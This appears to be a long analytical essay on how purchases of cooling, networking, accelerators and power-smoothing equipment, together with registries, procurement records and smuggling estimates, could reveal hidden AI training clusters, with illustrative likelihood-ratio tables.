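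Racks this dense need liquid cooling. Coolant distribution units pump liquid through metal plates attached to the chips and pass the heat to the building's water system. One unit commonly serves a megawatt or two, so a 100 MW cluster would need between 50 and 100. Other data centers have begun to buy these units too. In an Uptime Institute survey that Jhaveri cites, 22 percent of data-center operators used some direct liquid cooling and another 61 percent would consider it.

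The network needs switches, which direct traffic between machines, and optical transceivers, small plug-in devices that turn electrical signals into light and back. AI clusters use unusually large numbers of both because accelerators working on one job exchange data constantly. In a network with three layers of switches and enough capacity for every accelerator to send at full speed, each accelerator accounts for three links, with a transceiver at both ends of each. A cluster of 78,000 accelerators would then need up to about 470,000 transceivers. The number is lower when builders use copper cables for the shortest links, as they often do.

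Cloud companies and telephone networks also buy fast transceivers in bulk, and so do supercomputing centers. A cryptocurrency mine needs hardly any, because its machines barely communicate with one another. The network order is therefore one of the best ways to tell an AI cluster from a mine that uses the same amount of power. (Whether it can also separate training from inference is a harder question.)

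### Accelerators and their owners

Almost nobody buys a large number of AI accelerators for anything except AI, so the chip order is the most diagnostic purchase on the list. But an order is hard to connect to a site, because large companies buy for many sites. The research firm Omdia estimated that in 2024 Microsoft bought 485,000 of Nvidia's then-leading chips, Meta 224,000, Amazon 196,000, Google 169,000 and Oracle 125,000. Even Oracle's purchases would have filled a 100 MW cluster with tens of thousands of chips to spare, but they might just as well have gone to ten smaller sites. An order for 78,000 chips from a little-known company is much easier to interpret.

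Epoch AI estimates that the same five companies owned 71 percent of the world's AI computing power by the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. Koopmanschap and Barten report, from Epoch AI's data, that researchers can trace 15.7 million of 20.2 million frontier AI chips, or about 78 percent, to an owner. Of the remaining 4.5 million, 1.12 million belong to Chinese buyers as a group and 3.36 million to smaller companies and unknown owners.

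Koopmanschap and Barten describe these as chips, but the figures are almost certainly H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) puts Google's share at around 5 million H100-equivalents, roughly a quarter of the world total, which fits a total of 20.2 million only if both figures use that unit. The number of physical chips is different, because newer chips count for more than one H100 and older ones for less.

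Epoch AI mostly estimates who owns the chips from financial data rather than by following individual shipments. Its *Methodology* explains that Nvidia attributes about half of its data-center revenue to its four or five largest customers. Epoch AI divides that half among the companies using analysts' estimates, then checks the result against each company's spending on buildings and equipment. Many chips reach their owner through a server manufacturer, which makes a direct count even harder.

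The resulting uncertainty is large compared with a single cluster. The confidence interval for the chips Google designs for itself runs from 3.1 to 4.5 million H100-equivalents, a spread of 1.4 million, while a 100 MW cluster holds about 0.1 million. An owner could add or lose several such clusters without visibly changing the estimates.

Koopmanschap and Barten use the figures to set a rough upper limit on the largest hidden cluster. They think researchers could trace much of the 4.5 million with more work, leaving about a million H100-equivalents without a known owner, enough for around ten clusters of 100 MW. This is a useful limit on what an unknown buyer could have assembled, but it does not cover a known owner with an undeclared site. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* tracks who owns the chips, not where they are. When Koopmanschap and Barten wrote, Epoch AI had located the buildings that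 held about 15 percent of the total. Its ownership figures also leave out chips smuggled past export controls.

High-bandwidth memory consists of memory chips stacked in layers and placed next to the processor so that data reaches it quickly. An H100 has five stacks, so 78,000 H100s need 390,000 stacks. Only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make this memory, and they sell it mainly to companies that design or assemble accelerators. A data-center operator gets the memory inside finished accelerators and would have no use for loose stacks. A large order is therefore strong evidence that the buyer is making accelerators, but it is little help in determining where those accelerators will go.

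### Ranking the purchases

The ratios below are rough estimates, chosen to fit the figures above. They compare a 100 MW AI cluster with two alternatives that use the same power. The last column shows the probability that a data center of that size is an AI cluster, starting from an even chance and updating with the ratio in the second column.

| Purchase for one site | Ratio against an ordinary data center | Ratio against a factory or cryptocurrency mine | Main reason | An even chance becomes |
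|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 or more accelerators | About 100 | About 100 | Hardly any other use; false reports limit the ratio | 99% |
| Hundreds of racks above 60 kilowatts | 20 | About 100 | Supercomputers are the main other buyers | 95% |
| Hundreds of thousands of fast transceivers | 9 | About 100 | Cloud companies buy many; mines and factories need few | 90% |
| Coolant distribution units | 4 | 9 | Some ordinary data centers now use them | 80% |
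| Gas turbines | 3 | 1 | Builders in a hurry avoid the wait for the grid; power companies and factories buy turbines too | 75% |
| Batteries and backup generators | 1 | 3 | Nearly all data centers have them; most mines do not | 50% |
| Chillers and cooling towers | 1 | 1 | Any site with this much heat needs cooling | 50% |
| Transformers and switchgear | 1 | 1 | Any site with this much power needs them | 50% |

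The value in the top row is limited to about 100 by the assumption that 1 percent of ordinary sites are falsely reported to have received a huge chip delivery.

The ratios in a column should not be multiplied together, because the purchases are not independent. Nearly every buyer of 60-kilowatt racks needs liquid cooling, so the racks and the coolant distribution units have a combined ratio of about 20, rather than the 80 that multiplying would give. The transformers, switchgear and chillers likewise all depend on the site's size in megawatts, which the starting estimate of an even chance already takes into account.

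Xie and colleagues tested combinations of this kind on real sites. They started with 181 sites where public evidence established AI use, and trained a model to find rules about power, rack density and cooling that picked out similar sites. They then tested each rule on companies left out of the training data and measured its enrichment, which is the share of known AI sites among the sites the rule selects, divided by their share among all sites.

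Enrichment is close to a likelihood ratio but smaller, because its denominator includes the AI sites. If AI sites make up 4 percent of all sites and 40 percent of the sites a rule selects, the enrichment is 10 and the likelihood ratio is 16. Xie and colleagues treat the rules as a way to find promising candidates, not as proof. They classify a site with no public evidence of AI as unresolved rather than as an ordinary data center, because it may still be used for AI.

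### How liquid cooling gains and loses value

The ratio of 4 for coolant distribution units will probably not last. In the illustrative figures below, AI clusters adopt liquid cooling first and ordinary data centers follow. The 22 percent is the share of operators in the Uptime survey who use liquid cooling, and the 61 percent is the share who would consider it.

| Stage | AI clusters that buy it | Ordinary data centers that buy it | Ratio if the site buys it | Ratio if the site does not |
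|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few sites of any kind use it | 20% | 5% | 4 | 0.84 |
| Most AI clusters use it | 90% | 5% | 18 | 0.11 |
| Some ordinary data centers follow | 90% | 22% | 4.1 | 0.13 |
| Most ordinary data centers follow | 98% | 61% | 1.6 | 0.05 |

Buying liquid cooling became stronger evidence of a large AI cluster when AI chips became too hot for air cooling, but that evidence weakens as other data centers adopt it. Dell'Oro expects liquid cooling to be the fastest-growing part of the market for data-center equipment as it goes from optional to required. The 22 percent in the third row may overstate how much the evidence has weakened, because it counts operators who use some liquid cooling anywhere, and many of them presumably use it for AI.

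The amount of liquid cooling a site buys should stay informative for longer than whether it buys any, because many existing data centers add a small liquid-cooled area for a few AI racks and keep air cooling everywhere else. If 90 percent of AI clusters but only 2 percent of ordinary data centers would order enough liquid-cooling units for a whole 100 MW site, an order of that size has a likelihood ratio of 45, even if a small order has a ratio of 4.

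Meanwhile, the absence of liquid cooling becomes stronger evidence against an AI cluster. In the last row, an analyst who can see all of a site's orders and finds only air cooling should lower the probability of an AI cluster from 50 percent to about 5 percent. The exception is a builder willing to use older accelerators. Servers with eight H100s can run on air cooling alone, so a builder who wanted to avoid attention could buy those and accept a larger building and a higher electricity bill.

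## Can any purchase show that a cluster is for frontier training?

An order for 50,000 accelerators is nearly conclusive evidence of an AI cluster, but weak evidence of what the owner will do with it, because the same chips can train a new frontier model or run an existing one for customers.

People may cite such an order as evidence for any of four claims: that the site is a data center, that it holds AI accelerators, that its owner trains frontier models there, or that the owner is breaking a rule. Each claim has a different alternative, so the same order can have a different likelihood ratio for each. The illustrative ratios below are for an order of 78,000 accelerators, enough for a 100 MW cluster.

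| Claim | Alternative | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|
| The site is a data center | It is a factory | About 100 |
| It holds AI accelerators | It is an ordinary data center | About 100 |
| Its owner trains frontier models there | The owner only runs existing models | About 1 |
| The owner is breaking a rule | The owner trains models within the rules | About 1, unless the rules change who buys |

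The first two ratios stop at about 100 to allow for false reports.

Suppose officials think there is an even chance that a site holds an AI cluster, that 30 percent of clusters this large train frontier models, and that 5 percent of the owners who train them break a rule. The chance of a violation at the site is then 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.05, or 0.75 percent. The accelerator order raises the first figure to 99 percent but doesn't change the other two, so the chance of a violation rises only to about 1.5 percent.

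### How training differs from inference

In each step of training, every accelerator works on its own share of the data and calculates how to change the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behavior. The accelerators then combine their results over the network, and none can begin the next step until all have finished. Inference needs much less coordination because each group of accelerators holds its own copy of the model and answers requests without waiting for other groups.

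A large training run needs a fast network across the whole cluster, and it makes power use rise and fall across the cluster at the same time. If any purchase is unique to training sites, it is probably equipment for that network or for handling those power swings.

### Fast networks

Network equipment per accelerator would be a good test if inference sites bought only the network they needed. A cluster whose accelerators can all communicate at full speed may need about six transceivers per accelerator, while a site that links accelerators only within small groups needs far fewer. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) uses this difference to propose a limit on inference sites. Chips would be in groups of 128, with fast links inside each group and links to the outside that could carry text but would be too slow for the results that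 accelerators exchange in training.

But sellers offer the full network to inference customers too. *Advancements in AI Factory with NVIDIA Blackwell Ultra* (2025), a set of Nvidia slides published by the reseller M Computers, presents one server with 800-gigabit networking for both "training and inference of complex models". Another reseller's page, OpenZeka's *NVIDIA GB300 NVL72*, advertises racks connected by Nvidia's fastest networks as a platform for inference. This marketing doesn't show how many inference sites buy the full network. Still, a buyer has a reason to pay for it if they may later want to train models or rent the cluster to someone who does.

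Suppose 90 percent of training clusters and 50 percent of large inference sites buy a full-speed network. The purchase then has a likelihood ratio of 1.8, which raises a 30 percent chance that a site is for training to 44 percent. Not buying one has a ratio of 0.2 (0.1 divided by 0.5), which lowers the same 30 percent chance to 8 percent, so a missing network is stronger evidence than a purchased one.

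### Equipment that smooths power swings

Accelerators draw close to their maximum power while they calculate and much less while they exchange results. According to *EasyRider* (2026), which proposes a new power supply for AI racks, an H100's power use falls by 80 percent almost instantly. An H100 draws about 700 watts, so if 78,000 of them pause together, the site's demand drops by about 44 MW.

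*Power Stabilization for AI Training Datacenters* (Choukse, Warrier and colleagues, 2025), a paper by researchers at Microsoft, OpenAI and Nvidia, explains why power companies worry about these power swings. In one large training job, the swings were strongest between 0.2 and 3 cycles per second, close to frequencies at which turbine shafts and long transmission lines naturally vibrate. Repeated swings at such a frequency can damage a generator or destabilize a grid. In January 2019, swings of about 200 MW at a faulty power plant in Florida set off oscillations that stopped only when operators took the plant out of service.

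*From Barrier to Bridge* (2026) reports that ordinary industrial loads do not swing in such tight synchrony, and Uptime Institute's *Handling AI power fluctuations at the root cause* (2026) reports that inference does not create similar patterns. Equipment that removes the synchronized swings would therefore seem to be ideal evidence of training, because inference sites do not need it.

However, a training site may not have to buy anything extra. Choukse and colleagues compare three remedies:

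- **Software.** When an accelerator's activity drops, a program gives it unneeded matrix multiplications to keep its power use up. The program they built slowed training by less than 5 percent.
- **A feature of the chip.** Nvidia's GB200 accelerators can hold their power use above a minimum of up to 90 percent of the maximum. In a simulation, this raised energy use by 10.5 percent.
- **Energy storage in the rack.** Capacitors or batteries charge when the accelerators pause and discharge when they resume, which wastes little energy but costs more.

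Software leaves no trace in purchase records. *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (2026) reports that a software smoother alone completely removed the training pulses on a very large cluster. Oracle's *A Tiny GPU Heartbeat for Smoothing AI Power Spikes* describes a similar program the company could run on machines it already had.

Energy storage is becoming a standard part of the rack. NVIDIA's *How New GB300 NVL72 Features Provide Steady Power for AI* explains that capacitors fill about half of the rack's new power supplies and that the design cuts peak demand from the grid by up to 30 percent. The company is also bringing the design to the older GB200 racks and recommends that all data center operators consider such technology. A customer who buys these racks for inference also gets the capacitors, so the purchase has a likelihood ratio of about 1.

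The capacitors hold 65 joules per accelerator, enough to fill a 1,000-watt gap for 65 milliseconds. For longer pauses, a training site needs one of the other remedies or larger batteries. Choukse and colleagues suggest site-wide batteries for the biggest future clusters, and *AI Training Load Fluctuations at Gigawatt-scale* (Eliahou Ontiveros, Patel and Pandey, 2025) connects the problem with Tesla's large Megapack batteries. An order for fast-responding batteries beyond what backup normally requires is the most promising evidence of training in this group, although inference sites may also want them to reduce peak demand or cope with a weak grid connection.

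The strength of that evidence depends partly on how large a power swing the local power company permits. The chip feature still allows swings of at least 20 percent of maximum power, or at least 20 MW for a 100 MW job. If the power company permits only 10 MW, the owner has to add software or storage. Suppose 30 percent of training sites and 10 percent of inference sites normally order such batteries, so training sites are three times as likely to order them. If a strict limit raises the training figure to 60 percent and leaves the inference figure unchanged, training sites become six times as likely to order them.

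Smoothing can also hide training from a power company, which could otherwise recognize it from the pulses on its meter. *EasyRider* proposes a power supply that turns the 80 percent drop in power into a gradual change on the grid over tens of seconds. A steady load is therefore poor evidence that a site is not training.

The GB200 feature also wears out. Oracle says the smoothing features in some newer Nvidia racks last one to two years, depending on use. Choukse and colleagues are more optimistic and call the expected life reasonable compared with the usual five years for an accelerator. They add that the chip has a lifetime counter. An inspector who could read it might learn whether the owner had used the feature, which the purchase cannot show.

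### Large storage

Training runs need storage for training data and for checkpoints, which are regular saves of the model's state that keep a failure from destroying weeks of work. This storage is a small purchase for a cluster of this size.

A model with a trillion weights takes up 2 terabytes at two bytes per weight. If the other data needed to resume training brings a checkpoint to 10 terabytes, a hundred checkpoints take up 1,000 terabytes. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) cites a price of $90 for a 2-terabyte drive, so the 500 drives needed would cost about $45,000. If each drive wrote only one gigabyte per second, together they could save a checkpoint in 20 seconds.

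Operators of inference sites can afford the same storage. Baker and colleagues estimate that keeping the data an inference service processes for a month would add on the order of 0.01 percent to its costs. An operator that stores users' conversations and files could easily buy more drives than the operator of a training site.

### Comparing the candidates

The illustrative figures below compare a 100 MW training cluster with an inference site of the same size.

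| Purchase | Training sites that buy it | Inference sites that buy it | Ratio if bought | Ratio if not bought | A 30% chance of training becomes, if bought |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast-responding batteries beyond normal backup | 30% | 10% | 3 | 0.78 | 56% |
| Full-speed network across the site | 90% | 50% | 1.8 | 0.2 | 44% |
| Racks with built-in smoothing | 80% | 70% | 1.1 | 0.67 | 33% |
| 1,000 terabytes of fast storage | 95% | 90% | 1.1 | 0.5 | 31% |

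None of these ratios is high enough to show that a cluster is for frontier training. Multiplying the first two would give 5.4, but the true combined ratio is lower because an inference company that buys a full network in case it trains models later is also more likely to buy the batteries.

### Reinforcement learning and split training

Two changes in how companies train models weaken even these modest signals. The first is the growth of reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks, a program or another model scores the attempts, and training adjusts the weights to favor what scored well. The model produces its attempts by inference, so much of the work can run on accelerators that look like part of a chatbot service. These accelerators return text and periodically receive updated weights, but they do not have to synchronize with each other.

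Suppose half of the sites in frontier training projects only generate attempts and buy full-speed networks as often as other inference sites do. The share of training-project sites with such a network then falls from 90 to 70 percent, and the ratio falls from 1.8 to 1.4. Baker and colleagues expect that data generated by inference may make up a growing part of training, which is one reason they consider a simple division between training and inference too coarse for verifying most rules. Whether a site that only generates attempts counts as training depends on how a rule defines the term.

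One training run can also now use several sites. Google trained its first Gemini models across multiple data centers, and researchers have developed methods in which distant sites combine their results less often. Scher and Thiergart expect that it will become feasible to divide a run that needs 100,000 H100s among 20 sites with 5,000 each. They also expect that a state determined to break an agreement could easily afford this, even if splitting the work added 30 percent to the cost.

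Each site would draw about 6 MW, roughly as much as 5,500 American homes. If its accelerators paused together, demand would drop by less than 3 MW, which is much easier for a grid to absorb. No site would order a network for tens of thousands of accelerators. The sites would need good connections to one another, but large cloud companies already buy those. But splitting does not reduce the total number of accelerators, which is one reason Scher and Thiergart would rather track chips than search for data centers.

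### How a rule changes the ratio

A purchase is also weak evidence of a violation because the owner of almost any large cluster could quickly break a limit on training, so the purchase does little to identify the owners who will. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a ban on training runs that use more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations. At full speed, 78,000 H100s could perform that many in less than four hours. An owner who used 99 percent of the cluster for permitted inference could reach the limit with the other 1 percent in about 15 days.

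Rules can make purchases more informative by changing what innocent buyers do. Suppose 1,000 innocent buyers and one buyer with a covert cluster each buy large numbers of accelerators. The odds that any given buyer is the covert one are 1 to 1,000. A government then requires every owner to register. 99 percent of innocent buyers obey, and the covert buyer is certain not to. Only 10 innocent buyers remain unregistered, so the odds that an unregistered buyer is the covert one are 1 to 10. Failing to register has a likelihood ratio of 100 because the covert buyer is 100 times as likely to do it as an innocent one.

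| Innocent buyers who register | Innocent buyers left unregistered | Likelihood ratio | Odds that an unregistered buyer is the covert one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 100 | 10 | 1 to 100 |
| 99% | 10 | 100 | 1 to 10 |
| 99.9% | 1 | 1,000 | 1 to 1 |

The ratio is very sensitive to honest mistakes. If poor record-keeping makes 1 percent of registered buyers look unregistered, about 10 more innocent buyers end up on the list, and the odds fall to about 1 to 20. A resale or a misspelled company name could cause such an error.

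The table also assumes that the covert buyer stays out of the registry. A clever one might register and lie about how it uses the chips. If covert buyers do this half the time, failing to register has a ratio of 50 and registering has a ratio of about 0.5, so registration is only mildly reassuring.

Even at odds of 1 to 10 that a buyer is covert, an accusation would usually be wrong, but a government can realistically question all 11 buyers. If nine of the 10 innocent buyers register when asked and the covert buyer does not, the odds rise to 1 to 1. Baker and colleagues propose a similar sequence for ambiguous findings, in which a verifier would first request clarification, then investigate the site, and ask for more intrusive checks or a temporary shutdown only if doubts remained.

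The registry's threshold also matters. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues would require reporting of any cluster above 16 H100-equivalents, which would have cost about $500,000 in 2025. If that rule covered 100,000 innocent buyers and 99 percent obeyed, 1,000 would be unregistered. The ratio would still be 100, but the government would have a hundred times as many buyers to question. The proposal would register the largest clusters on the first day and the smallest in the second year, so in the first year a small cluster's absence from the registry would be almost no evidence that its owner was hiding it.

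A rule about networks could do the same for the training question. Suppose inference sites had to keep their links as slow as Scher and Thiergart suggest, and 98 percent complied. The share of inference sites with a full-speed network would fall from 50 to 2 percent, and the ratio for buying one would rise from 1.8 to 45. Buying one would then be good evidence of training at a site declared as inference-only.

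### Supplier and financial records

A registry alone cannot reveal an unregistered buyer. The government also needs an independent list of purchases to compare with the registry, and the three proposals differ on where that list would come from.

Scher and Thiergart would require companies along the chip supply chain to document every transfer, and each sale would update the chip registry with the new owner and location. They rate this registry as feasible within a year, given strong political support, though they have little confidence in most of their estimates of this kind. They also discuss a registry of data centers, perhaps covering every site above 1 MW. It could include tens of thousands of sites, and most would be irrelevant because more than 80 percent of data-center power goes to work other than AI.

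Scher, Abecassis and colleagues would start by having chip makers such as Nvidia and Huawei, and server makers such as Dell and Supermicro, hand over several years of sales records. Domestic authorities would compare all the records with owners' declarations, while foreign inspectors would check samples. The researchers rate these records as very useful to a government searching its own territory for clusters of 1,000 or more H100-equivalents, but somewhat useful for clusters of 100 or fewer. They reason that even classified government programs probably bought their chips through traceable channels.

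Baker and colleagues would have inspectors follow random samples of chips from factory to destruction. They treat audits of companies' cash flows and information from other data-center suppliers only as supplements, because a determined state could get around them. All three proposals therefore rely on records of chips, the purchase with the fewest innocent buyers outside AI.

I expect financial records to be most useful against companies. At the price Scher, Abecassis and colleagues give, 78,000 H100s cost about $2.4 billion, which few private firms could hide from an auditor. A state could hide that much in a military budget, and if the cluster were split across 20 sites, each would cost only about $160 million.

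Financial records could also help a little in judging whether a cluster is for training. A site that serves outside customers should have income from them, so a large cluster without such income is more likely to be training models. But it may instead be running models for a company's own staff or a government's own agencies. Baker and colleagues also suggest checking whether declared uses make sense. For example, a major AI company that claimed to have spent $1 billion of computing on weather simulations would deserve more questions.

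All three proposals use monitoring to find out what the chips are doing. Scher and Thiergart would have data centers account for their chips' working hours and have verifiers rerun part of the declared work. Baker and colleagues would use security features in the chips, devices that record network traffic and power use, and information from staff. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues would require every cluster above their threshold to be in a monitored facility, where inspectors would at first have continuous physical access to the chips.

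## What has procurement evidence revealed about hidden AI compute so far?

The chip registries in these proposals don't exist yet, so researchers have relied on Chinese tenders, customs data and court records since October 2022, when the United States began restricting exports of advanced AI chips to China. These sources provide good evidence that restricted chips reach China in large numbers and that military institutions buy some of them. Neither finding is much evidence of a secret state cluster, because ordinary Chinese companies also want these chips and have to get them the same way.

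### Chips in Chinese purchasing records

Universities, research institutes and military units in China publish many of their tenders and contract awards. According to Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), selling restricted chips is legal inside China, so these buyers have little reason to leave them out of these documents. In August 2024, C4ADS (2024) reported that it had reviewed more than 100,000 such documents for the New York Times and found 12 state-affiliated buyers of restricted Nvidia chips.

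A newer study, C4ADS (2026), found that Chinese universities and research institutions bought at least 56 restricted chips for $1.7 million in contracts from July 2025 to January 2026, often as part of much larger orders. C4ADS counted only chips named in a document and considers its count almost certainly too low. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought about 280,000 chips into China in 2025, or 140,000 in half a year. If that is right, C4ADS found about one in every 2,500 smuggled chips. Together, the 56 chips would draw about 70 kilowatts, less than some single AI racks.

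Many of the purposes buyers state are mundane. C4ADS's *Chinese Procurement of Restricted AI Chips* includes a university tender for two A800s to operate a container terminal by remote control, and a state institute's purchase of four A100s for a communications platform. C4ADS is wary of several buyers because of their ties to the defense industry.

Northwestern Polytechnical University, which does research on missiles and military aircraft, has been on the US Entity List since 2001. In October 2026 it bought two H200s for its management school, according to a Reuters review of 26 records carried in AsiaOne's *Military-linked Chinese university bought Nvidia H200 chips despite US blacklist, records show* (2026). Its cybersecurity school had already signed two contracts for access to servers with eight H200s each, for fine-tuning models and reinforcement learning. Other purchases were also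 small. Shenzhen University bought three H100s, according to *Chinese university bought chips despite U.S. blacklist* (2026). Political Wire's *Blacklisted Chinese Universities Procured Nvidia Chips* (2026) quotes CNN's finding that at least six blacklisted universities reported buying restricted chips.

Purchases like these do not prove that anyone smuggled the chips into China. When Reuters examined similar tenders in 2024, it could not determine whether the sellers had used stock from before the controls. Since January 2026 the US government has also approved some H200 exports to China case by case, so a reseller may have had chips that entered the country legally. Blacklisted universities still need a license, which officials normally refuse.

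The clearest evidence of military demand comes from tenders by China's armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA). In *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*, McFaul and Bresnick of Georgetown University draw on thousands of the PLA's AI-related procurement documents from the past three years and find hundreds of requests for advanced American-designed hardware. In May 2025, a PLA laboratory asked for 16 Nvidia H100 chips to model electromagnetic and infrared signatures. Another unit wanted 10 million core-hours on a supercomputer whose supplier could provide Nvidia V100 or A100 chips. Requests do not prove delivery, and McFaul and Bresnick acknowledge that the documents do not show how much of the hardware the PLA uses.

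*How the PLA Continued Procuring Nvidia AI Chips After U.S. Export Controls* (Costello, 2026), written for the data company WireScreen, analyzes more than 3,800 military and government records and traces 374 companies that supplied or bought the chips. Some records disguised American chips inside "domestic" Chinese servers, so a search for Nvidia's name would miss them. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese military has been acquiring Nvidia chips even post-Washington export controls* reports that The New York Times found in these records about 500 attempts by military units to obtain Nvidia hardware, including by units that simulate nuclear explosions.

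Military tenders that openly state a military purpose make the civilian purposes stated by universities a little more believable, since Chinese buyers evidently do not disguise everything. These tenders are also strong evidence that the PLA wants American chips. But a laboratory that publishes a request for 16 chips is doing ordinary military research in the open. A secret program to train a frontier model would need tens of thousands of chips and would be unlikely to advertise for them, so these tenders are about equally likely whether or not such a program exists (a likelihood ratio of about 1).

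### How many chips have smugglers moved?

Customs data come closer to showing diversion itself. C4ADS found 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025. The shipments were worth about $13.4 million in total and averaged $268,000 each, roughly the price of nine H100s.

Epoch AI tried to estimate the total, including unreported chips, with two separate calculations. The first starts from chips that prosecutors or journalists say left the legal supply chain. These come to almost 300,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, and two cases account for about 90% of them. In one, prosecutors accuse employees of the American server maker Supermicro of selling $2.5 billion of servers to a front company in Southeast Asia that passed many of them on to China. The other concerns Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud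 company that had fewer chips in its data centers than it had imported.

Epoch AI then discounts the total, because some allegations may be false and some chips may never have reached China, and divides by the share of smuggling that is discovered. It puts that share between 10 and 80 percent, with a median of 25 percent, an estimate influenced by research on tax evasion and corporate fraud. If 150,000 of the alleged H100-equivalents reached China, the total would be about 190,000 at a discovered share of 80 percent, 600,000 at 25 percent, and 1.5 million at 10 percent. Epoch AI's own range from this method is 180,000 to 1.6 million, so most of the uncertainty comes from the discovered share, which nobody can observe.

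The second calculation starts from the black market inside China. Epoch AI multiplies the number of sellers in 2024, which it estimates at 38 to 150, by the number of chips each sells in a year, between about 200 and 12,000. It then adds an allowance for buyers who bypass the sellers. The result is about 700,000 H100-equivalents, with a range of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

Combining Epoch AI's two calculations gives a median of 660,000 H100-equivalents through 2025, with a 90 percent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median is about a third of all the AI computing power in China and 3 percent of the world's. The agreement between the calculations is weaker support than it seems, because both include some of the same chips and news reports. An analyst at ChinaTalk had earlier estimated 452,000, but started from a 2024 estimate by the Center for a New American Security that Epoch AI also used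 as a model for its market calculation.

The estimate gives no breakdown by owner, but the reporting behind it describes a broad commercial market. One seller told the New York Times that companies ordered 200 or 300 chips at a time. A broker arranged a $120 million order for a Chinese maker of electrical appliances, and Epoch AI counts that order as 2,400 chips. The order was so large that Nvidia sent staff to check that the buyer had installed the equipment properly.

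### The desert data centers

In 2025, Bloomberg's *China wants to use 115,000 banned Nvidia chips* described something that looked more like a large project. It examined investment approvals, tenders and company filings for 39 planned data centers, mostly in the western regions of Xinjiang and Qinghai, whose operators wanted more than 115,000 H100s and H200s that they could not legally buy. According to Tom's Hardware's *China plans 39 AI data centers with 115,000 restricted Nvidia Hopper GPUs*, about 70 percent of the capacity, or some 80,500 chips, was to go into one state-owned site in Yiwu County. That site would be slightly larger than the 100 MW example cluster in the previous sections.

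The operators did not explain in their filings how they would get the chips, and Bloomberg found no evidence that China had amassed them. An operator with a smuggler lined up would list H100s, but so might one who named the best chip available to win approval and the cheap electricity that local officials were offering. The filings resemble the Iranian magnet inquiry because asking for the chips took little effort. Nvidia made a similar point in RCR Wireless' *China aims to deploy 115,000 Nvidia AI GPUs*, arguing that posting inquiries for restricted chips is very different from building a working data center.

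By June 2025, at least seven of the 39 projects were under way or had won tenders for computing services. Because construction costs much more than a filing, this is good evidence that somebody was building data centers, but it doesn't show which chips they would hold.

American officials doubted the plans, partly because they knew of no smuggling network able to deliver 100,000 chips to one place. Two former Biden administration officials estimated that China had about 25,000 restricted chips. That objection is now much weaker, because the Supermicro allegations alone involve about 80,000 chips by Epoch AI's count, although prosecutors traced only $510 million of the $2.5 billion in servers to China.

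If the chips did arrive, the Yiwu site would be a powerful cluster built in violation of American rules, but a poor example of a secret one, because its owners had named its location and intended hardware in public documents.

### What would point to a secret state project?

Like Iraq's front companies, smuggling alone is weak evidence of a secret project, because ordinary buyers also smuggle. A state project may be less likely to smuggle, because it could use Huawei's chips, which never appear in American sales records. McFaul and Bresnick found that many PLA tenders require domestic technology.

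Other facts could distinguish a secret state project from an ordinary company. Suppose that officials find a site in China with 10,000 smuggled chips, and that one in 200 such sites belongs to a secret state project and the rest to ordinary companies. The figures below are illustrative.

| What officials learn about the site | State project | Ordinary company | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
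| The chips came through brokers | 95% | 95% | 1 |
| Several unconnected brokers supplied it | 60% | 20% | 3 |
| Official records conceal the buyer's name | 40% | 4% | 10 |
| It has no outside customers and appears in no company filing | 70% | 10% | 7 |

If the last three facts were independent, their combined likelihood ratio would be 210, which would raise the chance of a state project from 0.5 percent to about 51 percent. The real figure would be lower, because a company that fears American sanctions has reason to do all three. Of these signs, only the concealed name is common in existing research. The Wire China's *Nvidia's China Partners and the PLA* explains that a redacted purchaser is generally a sensitive, state-controlled organization, but such organizations include ordinary military units that want one server.

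Evidence of where the chips went would help more than further purchase records. OODA Loop's *US embeds trackers in AI chip shipments to catch diversions to China* reported in August 2025 that American authorities had secretly put location trackers in some suspect shipments. A tracker signal from inside China would almost prove that someone had diverted that shipment. Signals from many shipments at one undeclared site would be the first direct sign of a hidden cluster.

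### The Commerce Department's red flags

Suppliers face the simpler question of whether a customer will pass the chips on illegally. In May 2025, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which enforces export controls, listed 11 warning signs in its *Industry Guidance to Prevent Diversion of Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits*. BIS gave no figures for how often honest customers show these signs. The percentages here are illustrative and assume a foreign company that orders several hundred AI servers.

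| Red flag | Diverting buyers | Honest buyers | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Never received such chips before October 2022 | 90% | 75% | 1.2 |
| 2. Received some before then, and many more since | 9% | 23% | 0.4 |
| 3. Home address, for more chips than a person could use | 5% | 0.1% | 50 |
| 4. Little or no presence online, or a website that differs suspiciously between languages | 40% | 8% | 5 |
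| 5. Unknown installation address or headquarters | 40% | 4% | 10 |
| 6. Recipient in a business that seldom needs such chips | 50% | 10% | 5 |
| 7. Address shared with, or similar to, that of a blacklisted party | 5% | 1% | 5 |
| 8. End user's address is a law office, virtual office or shipping company | 40% | 5% | 8 |
| 9. Buyer's address is in a country that requires a license | 5% | 20% | 0.25 |
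| 10. Data center cannot confirm it has the power, cooling or space | 40% | 2% | 20 |
| 11. Cloud company cannot confirm that its users are not Chinese | 60% | 30% | 2 |

The first two flags are almost worthless as evidence because together they cover nearly every customer. The only companies that avoid both bought early and have not bought many more since. The ninth flag is a reason to check for a license, but a smuggler would usually choose an address that does not need one.

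A residential address has the highest likelihood ratio but will rarely turn up. The tenth flag is the most useful because every honest owner needs electricity and cooling to run the chips, while a smuggler only needs somewhere to unload the boxes. In the Supermicro case, prosecutors allege that the front company lacked the capacity to store or use the servers it bought. If 2 percent of such customers are diverting chips, this flag alone raises the probability to about 29 percent, which is high enough to justify holding a shipment and asking questions.

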